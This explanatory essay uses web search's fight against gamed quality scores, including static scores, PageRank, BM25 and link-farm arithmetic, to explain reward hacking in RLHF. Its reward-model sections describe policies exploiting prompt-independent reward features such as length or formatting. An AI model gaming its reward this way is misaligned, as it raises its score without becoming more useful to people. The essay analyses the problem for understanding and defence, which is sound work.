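# What web search's struggle with gamed quality scores teaches about reward hacking

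## What do a search ranking and a reward model have in common?

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without doing what the people who set the reward wanted. The term comes from machine learning, where developers train language models against a numerical score and sometimes get a model that scores well but is not much more useful. Web search engines also turn a judgment about quality into a number, and in the 1990s site owners learned to raise that number without improving their pages. Much of their effort went into raising a quality score that a page keeps whatever the user searches for. Similarly, the scores that developers use to train language models can give credit for some features of an answer, such as its length, whatever the question was.

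### Ranking pages for a query

A user types a query into a search engine because they need information, but the query may express that need badly. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) defines relevance by the need rather than by the typed words. A page, meaning any document the engine can return, is relevant if the user would like to be pointed to it. The engine cannot observe whether the user would, so it computes a relevance score from what it has, mainly the words of the query and of the page.

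A standard relevance score is cosine similarity. The engine turns the query and the page each into a list of numbers, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. A word gets a larger number if it occurs often in the text and rarely in the whole collection. Treating the lists as vectors, the engine computes the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from 0 when the texts share no words to 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

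Many engines also keep a query-independent score, or static score, which they assign to each page before anyone searches. The motive, as Nayak and Raghavan, in *Scoring and results assembly*, put it to students at Stanford, is that the top results should be authoritative as well as relevant. Their examples of authority signals include a paper's citations, publication in certain newspapers, and PageRank, which scores a page by the links pointing to it. *Computing scores in a complete search system* (2009), a chapter of a Cambridge textbook, gives the simplest way to combine the two scores:

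net-score(q, d) = g(d) + cosine(q, d)

Here q is the query, d is the page, and g(d) is the static score, between 0 and 1. In this form the static score and the relevance score have equal weight, though an engine can weight them differently.

Suppose a well-known general guide to houseplants has a static score of 1, and four small specialist pages have 0.25 each. The relevance scores below are invented.

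| Query | General guide (relevance + static) | Specialist page (relevance + static) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| fern brown tips | 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40 | 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15 | Guide |
| repot orchid | 0.35 + 1.00 = 1.35 | 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.20 | Guide |
| water cactus winter | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 | 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.10 | Guide |
| wire a bonsai | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 | 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15 | Specialist |

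The specialist page is a better match than the guide in all four cases, but only the bonsai page ranks first. A specialist page needs a relevance lead of more than 0.75 to outrank the guide, and the other three fall short. If the guide's static score dropped to 0.25, all four specialist pages would come first without any change to the pages' text.

Robertson and Zaragoza justify adding such different things together by deriving the sum from probability. They start with the odds that a page is relevant to a query. Bayes' rule splits those odds into the odds that a page is relevant to this query before anyone looks at its features, and a factor for how much more probable those features are if the page is relevant than if it is not. If the features are statistically independent once relevance is known, the second factor becomes a product with one term per feature. Taking the logarithm turns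 the product into a sum without changing the order of the pages. Words that are not in the query drop out. Features such as a file's age or its number of incoming links stay in for every query, because the derivation assumes that they carry the same information about relevance whatever the user asked. Robertson and Zaragoza concede that the independence assumption is arguable, and defend it mostly by saying that such models work well in practice.

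The general form is then

s(q, d) = f(q, d) + g(d) + h(q)

where f is the relevance score, g is the static score and h depends on the query alone. To rank two pages for one query, subtract their scores:

s(q, d₁) − s(q, d₂) = [f(q, d₁) − f(q, d₂)] + [g(d₁) − g(d₂)]

The term h(q) is the same for both pages, so it cancels, which is why Robertson and Zaragoza drop it early in their derivation. It would matter only to a system that needs the actual probability of relevance, such as a filter that estimates it for each incoming document. The difference g(d₁) − g(d₂) does not cancel, and it has the same value in every ranking that includes both pages.

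### Scoring responses to a prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is the text the model writes back. To collect preference data, developers show people (or another AI system) two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. A reward model learns from these records to assign a single number, r(x, y), to any prompt x and response y. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs the number.

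The link between the numbers and the recorded choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them. In practice it minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response that the judge chose and y_l the one the judge rejected.

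The reward model then serves as a training target for a second model, the policy. The policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The KL distance, explains Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the original, or reference, model. Altogether the policy π is trying to maximize

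E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the weight of the penalty.

For mathematics and code, developers can now often train a model by checking its final answer or running tests instead of using a learned reward model. But recent recipes still use reward models where no such check exists. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for reasoning models, begins its reinforcement learning with RLHF. It keeps mathematics and competitive programming out of that stage because the reward model may be less reliable there than a verifier. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts lowered the score on AIME25, a test of competition problems, by 2%. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable, and sometimes made it collapse. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, also trains against a learned reward model,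 with a penalty that grows linearly with the length of the response.

### The part of the reward that ignores the prompt

The sum for search carries over with the letters changed:

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + g(y) + h(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so h(x) cancels again. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL penalty. The prompt-independent part of the reward, g(y), remains in every comparison. The length deduction that *Rufus-Air* adds by hand is one such term.

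The two kinds of g work differently. In search, the same page is a candidate for thousands of queries, but a response written for one prompt rarely answers another. g(y) therefore affects the score through features that very different responses can share, such as length, headings or a confident tone.

The split between f and g is not unique, since adding any function of the response alone to g and subtracting it from f leaves every reward unchanged. Search engineers seldom have to worry about this, because they compute g(d) separately and store it. A reward model returns a single number, so we have to choose a convention for the split before we can discuss its prompt-independent part.

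The simplest convention is to define g(y) as the response's mean score over a chosen set of prompts, up to a constant shared by all responses. The result depends on which prompts are chosen. For the houseplant guide and its four queries, g would be about 1.29 instead of 1, because the guide is slightly relevant to all four and averaging adds that relevance to its quality score. Over a set of queries about tax law, g would fall back towards 1.

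Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, reject plain averaging, on the ground that it does not capture what the reward model prefers about the responses alone. They work with the reward gap between two responses, and split it into a prompt-free gap and a prompt-related gap. Their starting conditions concern information: the prompt-related preference should reveal nothing about the prompt-free one, and the prompt-free preference should contain nothing that comes from the prompt. These conditions turn out to be too weak. A split with plus infinity in one part and minus infinity in the other satisfies them, because each part then gives the same verdict on every pair and so carries no information at all. Mao and colleagues therefore also require the prompt-related part to carry as much information as possible. The solution is the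 number Δg for which

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x) − Δg) = ½

where Δr(x) is the reward gap under prompt x, and prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses weigh more. Once Δg is taken out, what remains favors neither response on average.

The choice of convention can change the answer substantially. Suppose the gap between two responses is 6 under one prompt and 0 under two others, all equally likely. The plain mean is 2. The rule of Mao and colleagues gives about 1.1, because σ flattens out and limits the effect of one extreme prompt. Any estimate of the prompt-independent part therefore needs to state its convention. By their test this part is often large, since a strong reward model's gaps stayed centered near their original values when they swapped in unrelated prompts.

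### What training does with a constant advantage

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which shows what a given g(y) is worth to the policy. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the objective for a single prompt becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

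The left-hand term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL distance on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Any h(x) term in the reward multiplies the probability of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

Now compare two responses. Z(x) cancels, leaving

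π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp(Δf/β) · exp(Δg/β)

where Δf and Δg are the advantages of y₁ over y₂ in each part of the reward. The factor exp(Δg/β) does not contain x. A prompt-independent advantage multiplies the odds by the same amount under every prompt.

If Δg = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. Suppose two answers fit the prompt equally well, but the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the plain one as the one with bullet points. If the reward model gives the bullet points an extra 0.5, then at the optimum the bulleted answer is about 1.5 times as likely as the plain one.

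A reward gap of 0.5 is a weak preference. By the Bradley–Terry formula, judges would choose the bulleted answer about 62 times in 100, or at odds of 1.65 to 1. The optimum raises those odds to the power 1/β, here the tenth power, which gives a factor of roughly 148. With β = 0.5 the factor would be only 2.7. A response that fits its prompt worse by 0.5 also loses the whole advantage, just as the houseplant guide lost the bonsai query. The optimum is where training would end if the optimization were perfect, but real runs stop earlier. The released *Rufus-Air* model, for example, is the checkpoint from iteration 29 of its run.

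### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A prompt-independent advantage is not necessarily bad. If judges favor clear writing on every prompt, g(y) should reward clear writing. Problems arise because all these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what someone really wants. The Cambridge chapter calls cosine similarity "only a proxy for the user's perceived relevance". Lambert makes the same point about reward models, whose scores at best correlate with how useful a chatbot is to its users.

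The classic warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in his writing on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The version most people quote came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates Goodhart's law with bank regulation. If a bank must hold capital reserves of 3% under some exact definition, its accountants will arrange the balance sheet to satisfy that definition, and the reserve figure becomes a worse guide to whether the bank is sound.

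Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law in training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term for cases where optimization shifts the policy towards responses that maximize a proxy reward but are worse by the developers' true objective. The everyday use is broader and also covers a reward that rises while real quality stays flat. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that games its reward model gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but that reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Typically, true quality improves for a while and then declines. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) study the prediction that optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond a critical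 point lowers performance on the true objective.

Errors in a proxy matter even when they are as often too low as too high, because choosing the option with the highest score favors those whose scores are too high. Arbital describes ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value are off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates are off by about $100. Every estimate is right on average, but someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because only their estimates can be far too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for cases of this effect where the thing being maximized is a proxy for human values.

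Yudkowsky tells a story about AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s. Someone searching for an omelet recipe wants a good one, which is hard for a computer to recognize. But it can easily count how often a page contains the word "omelet", and among the pages that already existed this count was a decent guide, since pages about dogs seldom mention omelets. Once many people searched this way, appearing in the results became profitable, so spammers repeated "omelet" throughout pages that sold something else, a practice called keyword stuffing. The story is an illustration without measurements, and real engines used more than a raw count.

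He quantifies the selection effect with a simple model. Let V be the true value of a page, D the error, and U = V + D the proxy. Suppose V and D are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, a page with U = 3 then has V = 1.5 and D = 1.5, so half of its score is error. If the variance of D is 10 instead, a page with U = 11 has an average V of 1 and D of 10. In general, the expected V is U multiplied by var(V)/(var(V) + var(D)).

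Even in the noisy case, the selected page is better than average, and choosing the highest U is still the best strategy available. Arbital credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with a similar observation, and says that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. The Gaussian model explains disappointment but not the collapse of a search engine, which Yudkowsky explains by the behavior of spammers. The model assumes a fixed set of pages with random errors, but spammers searched among all the pages they could write for ones where U was high and V was not.

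The word count in this story depends on the query, so it belongs to f(q, d). A seller who repeats "omelet" raises the page's score on searches for omelets but not on searches for mortgages. Adding "mortgage" would lower the page's omelet score under cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the page's list of word weights. Some relevance formulas also limit the benefit of repetition. In BM25, the formula that Robertson and Zaragoza develop, a word that occurs n times gets n/(k + n) of its maximum credit, before adjusting for page length. With k = 1.5, one occurrence gives 40% of the maximum, ten give 87%, and the next ninety add less than 12 points.

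## Why did search engines add query-independent scores, and how did they mix them with relevance?

A cap on repetition like BM25's makes keyword stuffing less effective, but it does not help an engine choose among thousands of pages that match a query without stuffing. By the late 1990s this choice had become the main difficulty. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), which introduced Google, reported that search indexes had grown by orders of magnitude while people still looked at only the first few tens of results. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its name.

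Word matching can favor the worse page even when nobody is cheating. Researchers had developed it mostly on small, controlled collections, such as scientific papers or news stories. On the web, Brin and Page found, it often returned very short pages containing just the query and a few other words. They saw a major engine answer the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". If every word has the same weight, the cosine score of that page is 2/√6, or about 0.82. A biography that uses each of the two names 50 times and 400 other words ten times each scores only 0.33, because its other words make its vector less similar to the query's.

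Cheating was also common. Judging by the .com domain, the commercial share of web servers rose from 1.5% in 1993 to more than 60% in 1997, and some companies specialized in manipulating search engines. Site owners abused any text that an engine read but visitors did not see, such as descriptive metadata. Brin and Page therefore looked for evidence from outside the page, such as its popularity or the reputation of its source. Links to the page were a good candidate because other people write them.

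A static score also saves time. Richardson, Prakash and Brill point out in *Beyond PageRank* (2006) that an engine can store its index in order of static score and stop scanning once no later page could beat the ones it has found. It can use the same score to decide which pages to recrawl first.

### PageRank

PageRank counts links, but a link is worth more if it comes from a page that itself scores high, and less if that page links to many others. For a page A, the formula is

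PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d · [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and N is the number of pages in total. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. Brin and Page print the first term as 1 − d and say that the scores add up to one. For that to be true, the term has to be divided by N, as it is here, and every page needs at least one outgoing link.

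They explain the formula with an imaginary "random surfer", who clicks on links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. In the formula above, the surfer follows a link with probability d and jumps with probability 1 − d.

In an example with four pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. Each page starts with a score of 0.25, and the formula is applied repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

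| Page | Links to | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.373 |
| B | C | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.196 |
| C | A | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.298 | 0.394 |
| D | C | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

C has three incoming links and A has one, but A scores almost as high because C passes its whole score to A. B also has one incoming link, but A splits its score between B and C. No page links to D, so D gets only its share of the random jumps. D still adds about 0.032 to C's score, and anyone can raise C's score further by creating more pages like D, as link farms do.

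Brin and Page claimed that a variant of this formula "can make it nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". In the variant, the bored surfer always jumps to one chosen page or group of pages. If all the jumps in the example go to A, the scores of A, B and C become 0.452, 0.192 and 0.356, and D's score falls to zero. D then has no score to pass on, and neither would a thousand copies of it. The paper reports no test of the claim, and the variant depends on somebody choosing the right starting pages.

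In the first version of Google, links also affected the relevance score, because the engine credited the words of a link to the page it pointed to. The engine counted how often the query words occurred in different places, such as titles, link text and body text. It converted each count to a weight that rose at first and then leveled off, and the weighted sum became the relevance score. It then combined this score with PageRank. Brin and Page do not explain how, except to say that no single factor should have too much influence. They had not yet done a user study, and the evidence they offer is their own experience and a sample search for "bill clinton", in which Google returned several pages from whitehouse.gov while most of the major commercial engines returned none.

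### Document priors

The odds of relevance are not the only route to a sum of the two scores. Hiemstra and Mihajlović (2010), in *A database approach to information retrieval*, give a short derivation for engines that treat each page as a table of word probabilities. In such a table, P(T|D) is the share of the words on page D that are the word T. Multiplying the probabilities of the query words gives P(Q|D), the probability that the page would "generate" the query. What the engine wants, though, is P(D|Q), the probability that D is the relevant page given the query. By Bayes' rule,

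P(D|Q) = P(Q|D) · P(D) / P(Q) ∝ P(Q|D) · P(D)

P(Q) is the same for every page, so it drops out, as h(q) did. P(D) is the document prior, the probability that a page is relevant before the engine has seen the query. It can be dropped only if it is the same for all pages. Taking logarithms gives

log P(D|Q) = log P(T₁|D) + … + log P(Tₗ|D) + log P(D) + constant

which is again a relevance score plus a static score.

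Suppose someone searches for "google" and wants Google's home page. The word makes up 2% of the text there and 10% of the text on a fan page, so the fan page scores 5 times as high on relevance. If the home page's prior is 100 times as high as the fan page's, its combined score is 20 times as high. In natural logarithms, the home page loses 1.6 on relevance and gains 4.6 from the prior.

The model applies the prior once per query but multiplies in a new relevance factor for each word. If the fan page were ahead by a factor of 5 on each word, it would be ahead by a factor of 125 on a three-word query, enough to overcome the prior. So in this model, a static advantage matters most for short queries.

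Hiemstra and Mihajlović use PageRank as their example of a prior. It stands in for the probability that a searcher wants a page, but it is the probability that a random surfer is on that page, and the two could differ by any amount. According to Robertson and Zaragoza, adding the logarithm of PageRank to a BM25-type score can work well in practice, but works much better if the logarithm is multiplied by an adjustable weight λ. This is the same as raising the prior to the power λ, so a weight of 0.5 would reduce the home page's advantage from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10.

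### Document length

Some query-independent preferences got into ranking functions by accident. If an engine counts matching words, long documents have an advantage on every query because they have more chances to contain a given word. The obvious correction is to divide by length, which is roughly what cosine similarity does.

That correction can go too far. *Document Length Normalization* (Singhal and colleagues, 1996) found that judges were more likely to mark longer documents as relevant, a tendency that cosine matching missed. Its evidence came from the test collection of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. A companion paper from the same year, Singhal, Buckley and Mitra's *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*, proposed that an engine should retrieve documents of each length about as often as documents of that length are relevant. Their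 method picks a pivot length and weakens the correction on both sides, so documents longer than the pivot lose less than before and shorter ones gain less.

BM25 has a similar compromise, which Robertson and Zaragoza explain by asking why an author would write a longer document. A wordy author takes more words to say the same thing, and dividing the counts by length is then the right correction. An author with more to say covers more ground, and dividing would penalize the document unfairly. Real collections contain both, so BM25 corrects partially. It multiplies the k in a word's share of credit, n/(k + n), by a length factor B:

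n/(k·B + n), where B = (1 − b) + b · (document length / average length)

The parameter b runs from 0, for no correction, to 1, for full correction. Suppose a word occurs four times in a document of average length and eight times in one that is twice as long. With k = 1.5, the shorter document gets 73% of the maximum. The longer one gets 84% if b = 0, 73% if b = 1, and 75% if b = 0.75. Values of b between 0.5 and 0.8 have worked well in experiments, though the best value depends on the documents and the queries. In a collection of answers to frequently asked questions, for example, length may have little to do with relevance.

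The original BM25 also had a separate term for length, which it added to a document's total score:

k₂ · |Q| · (average length − document length) / (average length + document length)

Here |Q| is the number of words in the query and k₂ is a weight. The term doesn't depend on which words the user typed, so it is very nearly a static score. Experiments showed it made little difference, and later versions left it out.

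### Choosing the curve

The raw values of static features are poor guides to how much weight a page should get. One page may have three incoming links and another three million, but that doesn't make the second a million times as likely to be relevant. In *Relevance Weighting for Query Independent Evidence*, Craswell, Robertson and colleagues (2005) developed FLOE, a method that uses training data to estimate the shape of a function for converting such a feature into points. They applied it to PageRank, the number of incoming links, the length of a page's address, and "click distance", the number of links a visitor must follow to reach the page from a starting page. In each case they transformed the feature with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and added the result to a BM25 score.

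The simple derivation of the sum assumes that the new feature is independent of the BM25 score, but FLOE does not. If pages with many links also tend to have text that scores highly on BM25, an engine that gave both scores full weight would count some of the evidence twice. Looking at the feature and the BM25 score together can show how much the feature adds, which may be nothing.

Robertson and Zaragoza, who were among the four authors, later reported that once PageRank had the right weight, replacing the logarithm with a tuned sigmoid improved the results only slightly more. They list three functions that had worked for them, where f is the raw feature and the λs are parameters to tune:

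- logarithmic: log(λ′ + f)
- rational: f/(λ′ + f)
- sigmoid: 1/(λ′ + exp(−λ″f))

The rational and sigmoid functions are saturating transforms, meaning they approach a maximum as the feature grows. The logarithm grows more and more slowly but has no maximum. On a fixed collection of pages the difference may be small, as their experience suggests, but it could be much larger when site owners can raise the feature themselves. If a page goes from 1,000 incoming links to 100,000 and λ′ = 100, the rational function rises from 0.91 to 0.999, so the extra 99,000 links add less than a tenth of the maximum. The logarithm rises by about 4.5, nearly twice what the page gained from its first 1,000 links. A saturating transform limits the reward for buying more links but still rewards a new site for its first few hundred.

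### Learning a static score from judgments

Richardson and colleagues at Microsoft asked how good PageRank was as a static score on its own. Few had tested this directly, although many believed PageRank was the best method available. Richardson's team computed it over 5 billion pages with about 370 billion links and compared it with fRank, a small neural network that combined many static features.

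Their training data came from human ratings of search results for 28,000 queries, about 500,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The queries were a random sample from Microsoft's search engine, so common ones appeared more often. To get a query-independent target, they gave each page the highest rating it had received for any query. A page rated 4 for one query and 0 for another counted as a 4, because they reasoned that it was probably a decent page. Averaging the two ratings would have given it a 2. The simplest convention for the prompt-independent part of a reward is the same kind of average, taken over prompts.

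They trained the network on 5 million pairs of pages in which one page had the higher rating. The loss depended on the difference between the network's two outputs, much as a reward model's loss depends on the difference between two rewards. They then measured how often the network put pairs of pages from queries it had not seen in the same order as the judges. Random ordering would get 50%. PageRank got 56.7%, and fRank with all its features got 67.4% (67.3% in the paper's abstract).

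| Feature group | Accuracy alone (%) | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 56.70 | 0.18 |
| Popularity: visits by users of Microsoft's browser toolbar | 60.82 | 0.78 |
| Incoming links and their text | 59.09 | 0.47 |
| Page: eight simple features, such as number of words | 63.93 | 5.42 |
| Domain: averages over the whole site | 59.03 | 0.10 |
| All features | 67.43 | – |

Every group did better than PageRank. Removing all the link-based groups at once lowered the score by only 0.6 points. PageRank favored technology sites such as the download pages for QuickTime and Internet Explorer, partly because so many pages had buttons linking to them. Another researcher's implementation of PageRank scored 56.5%, so a programming error probably doesn't explain its low score.

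Most of the rated pages were already near the top of the results for common queries, so the test only measured how well the scores separated fairly good pages. PageRank might do better at separating ordinary pages from junk. Using each page's highest rating also favors pages that turn up for many queries, since they have more chances to get a 4.

Richardson and colleagues argued that a learned score would be harder to manipulate. Spammers only need to get more links to raise a page's PageRank. A score with many features takes more work to manipulate, especially if the engine keeps the list of features secret. If spammers spoil one feature, retraining will reduce its weight. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. The eight page features contributed most of the accuracy, and they are the easiest for a site owner to change. Retraining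 would reduce the weight of a spoiled feature only after new ratings showed that it had stopped working.

### How Google and Baidu mix the scores

Google's current method is partly public because of the US government's antitrust case against the company. Two of the exhibits are notes of calls with Google engineers in early 2025, with the company's lawyers present. The notes are redacted, and they stress how easily rivals could copy Google's work if they got its data, a disputed point in the case. But both sets of notes describe the same broad structure.

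The Justice Department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records that engineers craft almost every signal by hand, apart from two systems that use language models. They look at data, choose a sigmoid or another function, and work out where its threshold should be. In the extreme case, they pick the midpoint manually. For most signals, they run a regression on data such as page content, clicks and human raters' labels. Kim said they work this way so that they know what to fix when something breaks.

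The relevance score, called topicality or T*, combines links pointing to the page, the words on the page, and how long users stayed there before returning to the results. The quality score, Q*, measures how trustworthy the page is. Kim described it as "largely static and largely related to the site rather than the query". He had started the page quality team 17 years earlier, when content farms were becoming a problem. PageRank is still an input to Q*. Kim described PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source, which sounds more like the 1998 variant with chosen starting pages than the basic formula.

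Google sometimes adjusts Q* to the query. Kim gave the example of a high-quality site with general information. If the query seems narrow and technical, Google may direct the user to a more technical site that is also of high quality. A score that is the same for every query cannot make this adjustment, so it cannot solve the problem of the houseplant guide that outranked the specialists.

In the other call, recorded in the Justice Department's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak said Google takes the logarithms of over 100 raw signals and adds them up with weights to form a few top-level signals. An internal debugging page shows each result's score on every top-level signal, along with the total. He described Google's traditional ranking as BM25-style. So the basic design was still a sum of transformed scores, although Google was rethinking the whole system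 around language models at the time.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, makes the weight of some static features depend on the query. *Pretrained Language Model based Web Search Ranking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ranker that Baidu had fully deployed. The ranker uses relevance and quality for all queries, authority mainly for queries in fields such as medicine and law, and recency for topics such as news and weather. A separate system analyzes the query and signals when authority or recency matters. The authority features, such as whether the site belongs to a government or how many followers the author has, are the same for every query.

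Li and colleagues built two versions. In one, a language model scores the text, a small separate network scores the numerical features, and the engine adds the results. In the other, the language model reads the numbers together with the text. They preferred the second version because it can learn how the features interact. For example, a government site might gain a lot on a question about drug doses but nothing on a search for song lyrics. However, the second version has no static score that an engineer can look up or change separately.

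### Putting the prior back into neural ranking

Most neural ranking models take a query and a page and return a single score, with no explicit prior. *Towards a Relevance Posterior in Neural Information Access* (Parry, Lionis and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models still have a prior, mixed into their parameters. Pages that judges mark as relevant tend to be well written and informative whatever the query, so a model trained on those judgments learns to favor such pages in general. It then has to recompute a page's quality for every query, even though that quality doesn't depend on the query.

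They propose to compute the prior once with a separate language model and add it back:

S(q, d) = s(q, d) + γ · u(d)

Here s is the existing ranker's score and u is the precomputed quality score. Parry and colleagues computed u with QualT5 models, which other researchers had trained to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones without seeing the query. The irrelevant passages were ones that BM25 had ranked highly, so the models could not succeed just by detecting junk. Parry and colleagues set γ to 1 and did not tune it.

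They tested the sum on TREC query sets from 2019 and 2020 with two rankers, BM25 and SPLADE. SPLADE is a neural model that adds related words to queries and documents. They also passed the top 100 results to RankZephyr, a language model that reorders them. The table gives nDCG@10 scores for the middle-sized quality model. These scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the most relevant results are near the top of the first ten.

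| Ranker and query set | Ranker alone | With prior | Reordered | Reordered, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, 2019 | 0.474 | 0.520 | 0.660 | 0.677 |
| BM25, 2020 | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.677 |
| SPLADE, 2019 | 0.731 | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.740 |
| SPLADE, 2020 | 0.720 | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.713 |

The prior improved BM25, which captures almost nothing about quality, but made SPLADE worse. Parry and colleagues suggest that SPLADE had already learned some of the same preferences, so adding the prior counted them twice. FLOE was designed to detect this kind of overlap. Alternatively, a weight of 1 may have been too high for SPLADE's scores. The experiment can't rule this out because γ was fixed.

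When RankZephyr reordered the results, the prior helped in all four cases, though only the gain for BM25 in 2020 was statistically significant. RankZephyr is sensitive to the order of the results it receives, and Parry and colleagues think the prior may give it a better starting order. With a reordering model that scores each passage separately, the prior changed the results by less than 0.01.

The gains also depended on the type of query. Searches for definitions, biographical facts, prices and dates tended to improve. Results for open-ended questions sometimes got slightly worse. Parry and colleagues suggest that the prior was promoting well-written passages that did not quite address the question.

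## How was link-based quality faked, and what did search engines do about it?

Link farms exploit the minimum score of (1 − d)/N that random jumps give every page, even a worthless one. A farm collects this score from many pages like D in the four-page example and sends most of it to one target.

Leskovec and Ghashami (2023) taught Stanford students in *CS246* that there are three kinds of pages for a spammer. The spammer controls some pages completely, can add links to others, such as blogs with open comments, and can't reach the rest, which make up most of the web. A link farm consists of pages the spammer controls, and links from blogs and similar pages bring in extra PageRank from outside.

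### The arithmetic of a link farm

Suppose k farm pages link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them and to nothing else. Let p be the target's score, b the score of each farm page, and x the PageRank that the target receives through links from outside. The PageRank formula gives

b = (1 − d)/N + d · p/k

p = (1 − d)/N + x + d · k · b

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = x + d²p + (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N, and therefore

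p = [x + (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N] / (1 − d²)

With d = 0.85, this is roughly 3.6x + 0.46k/N. The average page has a score of 1/N, so a farm of 1,000 pages gives its target about 460 times the average score without any links from outside the farm.

Much of the target's score comes from its link back to the farm. After a trip to the farm pages and back, 72% (d²) of the target's score returns, then 72% of that, and so on. This multiplies the score by 1 + 0.72 + 0.52 + …, or 3.6. If the target had no outgoing links, each farm page would add only 0.13/N.

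Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, prove that a fixed set of pages gives the target its highest score when the farm pages link only to the target, the target links only to farm pages, and every link from outside goes to the target. Their formula multiplies outside PageRank by 3.06 instead of 3.6 because they measure it before applying the damping factor of 0.85, and 0.85 × 3.6 = 3.06.

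Real PageRank scores are very unequal, so 460 times the average was not enough to reach the top. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) computed PageRank for the 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista, treating each site as one page. The top 86 sites had 5% of all the PageRank, and the next 665 had another 5%. If the scores add up to 1, the average site in the first group scored about 18,000 times the overall average, and the average site in the second about 2,300 times. By the farm formula, a spammer with no outside links would need about 39,000 sites to match the first group and 5,000 to match the second. Registering and hosting that many sites costs money, but some spammers did reach the second group, by farms or other means. Almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from it were spam.

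A link from a high-scoring outside page can replace hundreds of farm pages. Suppose a page has 10,000 times the average score and 100 outgoing links. Each link passes on 85 times the average score, as much as the target would get from 667 farm pages.

### Exchanges, comments and paid links

Spammers could also trade links with each other. If two farms of 100 pages stay separate, each target gets about 46 times the average score. If the two targets link to each other and stop linking back to their own farm pages, each gets 86 times the average. The total PageRank of the two farms doesn't change, but more of it goes to the targets, which are the pages the spammers want people to find.

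Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina extend this to ten farms, with 1,000 pages in the smallest and 10,000 in the largest. The targets can form a ring, where each links to the next, or they can all link to each other. Their formulas give these scores, as multiples of the average page's score:

| Farm | Alone | In a ring | All targets linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (1,000 pages) | 460 | 3,584 | 4,152 |
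| Largest (10,000 pages) | 4,595 | 4,322 | 5,200 |

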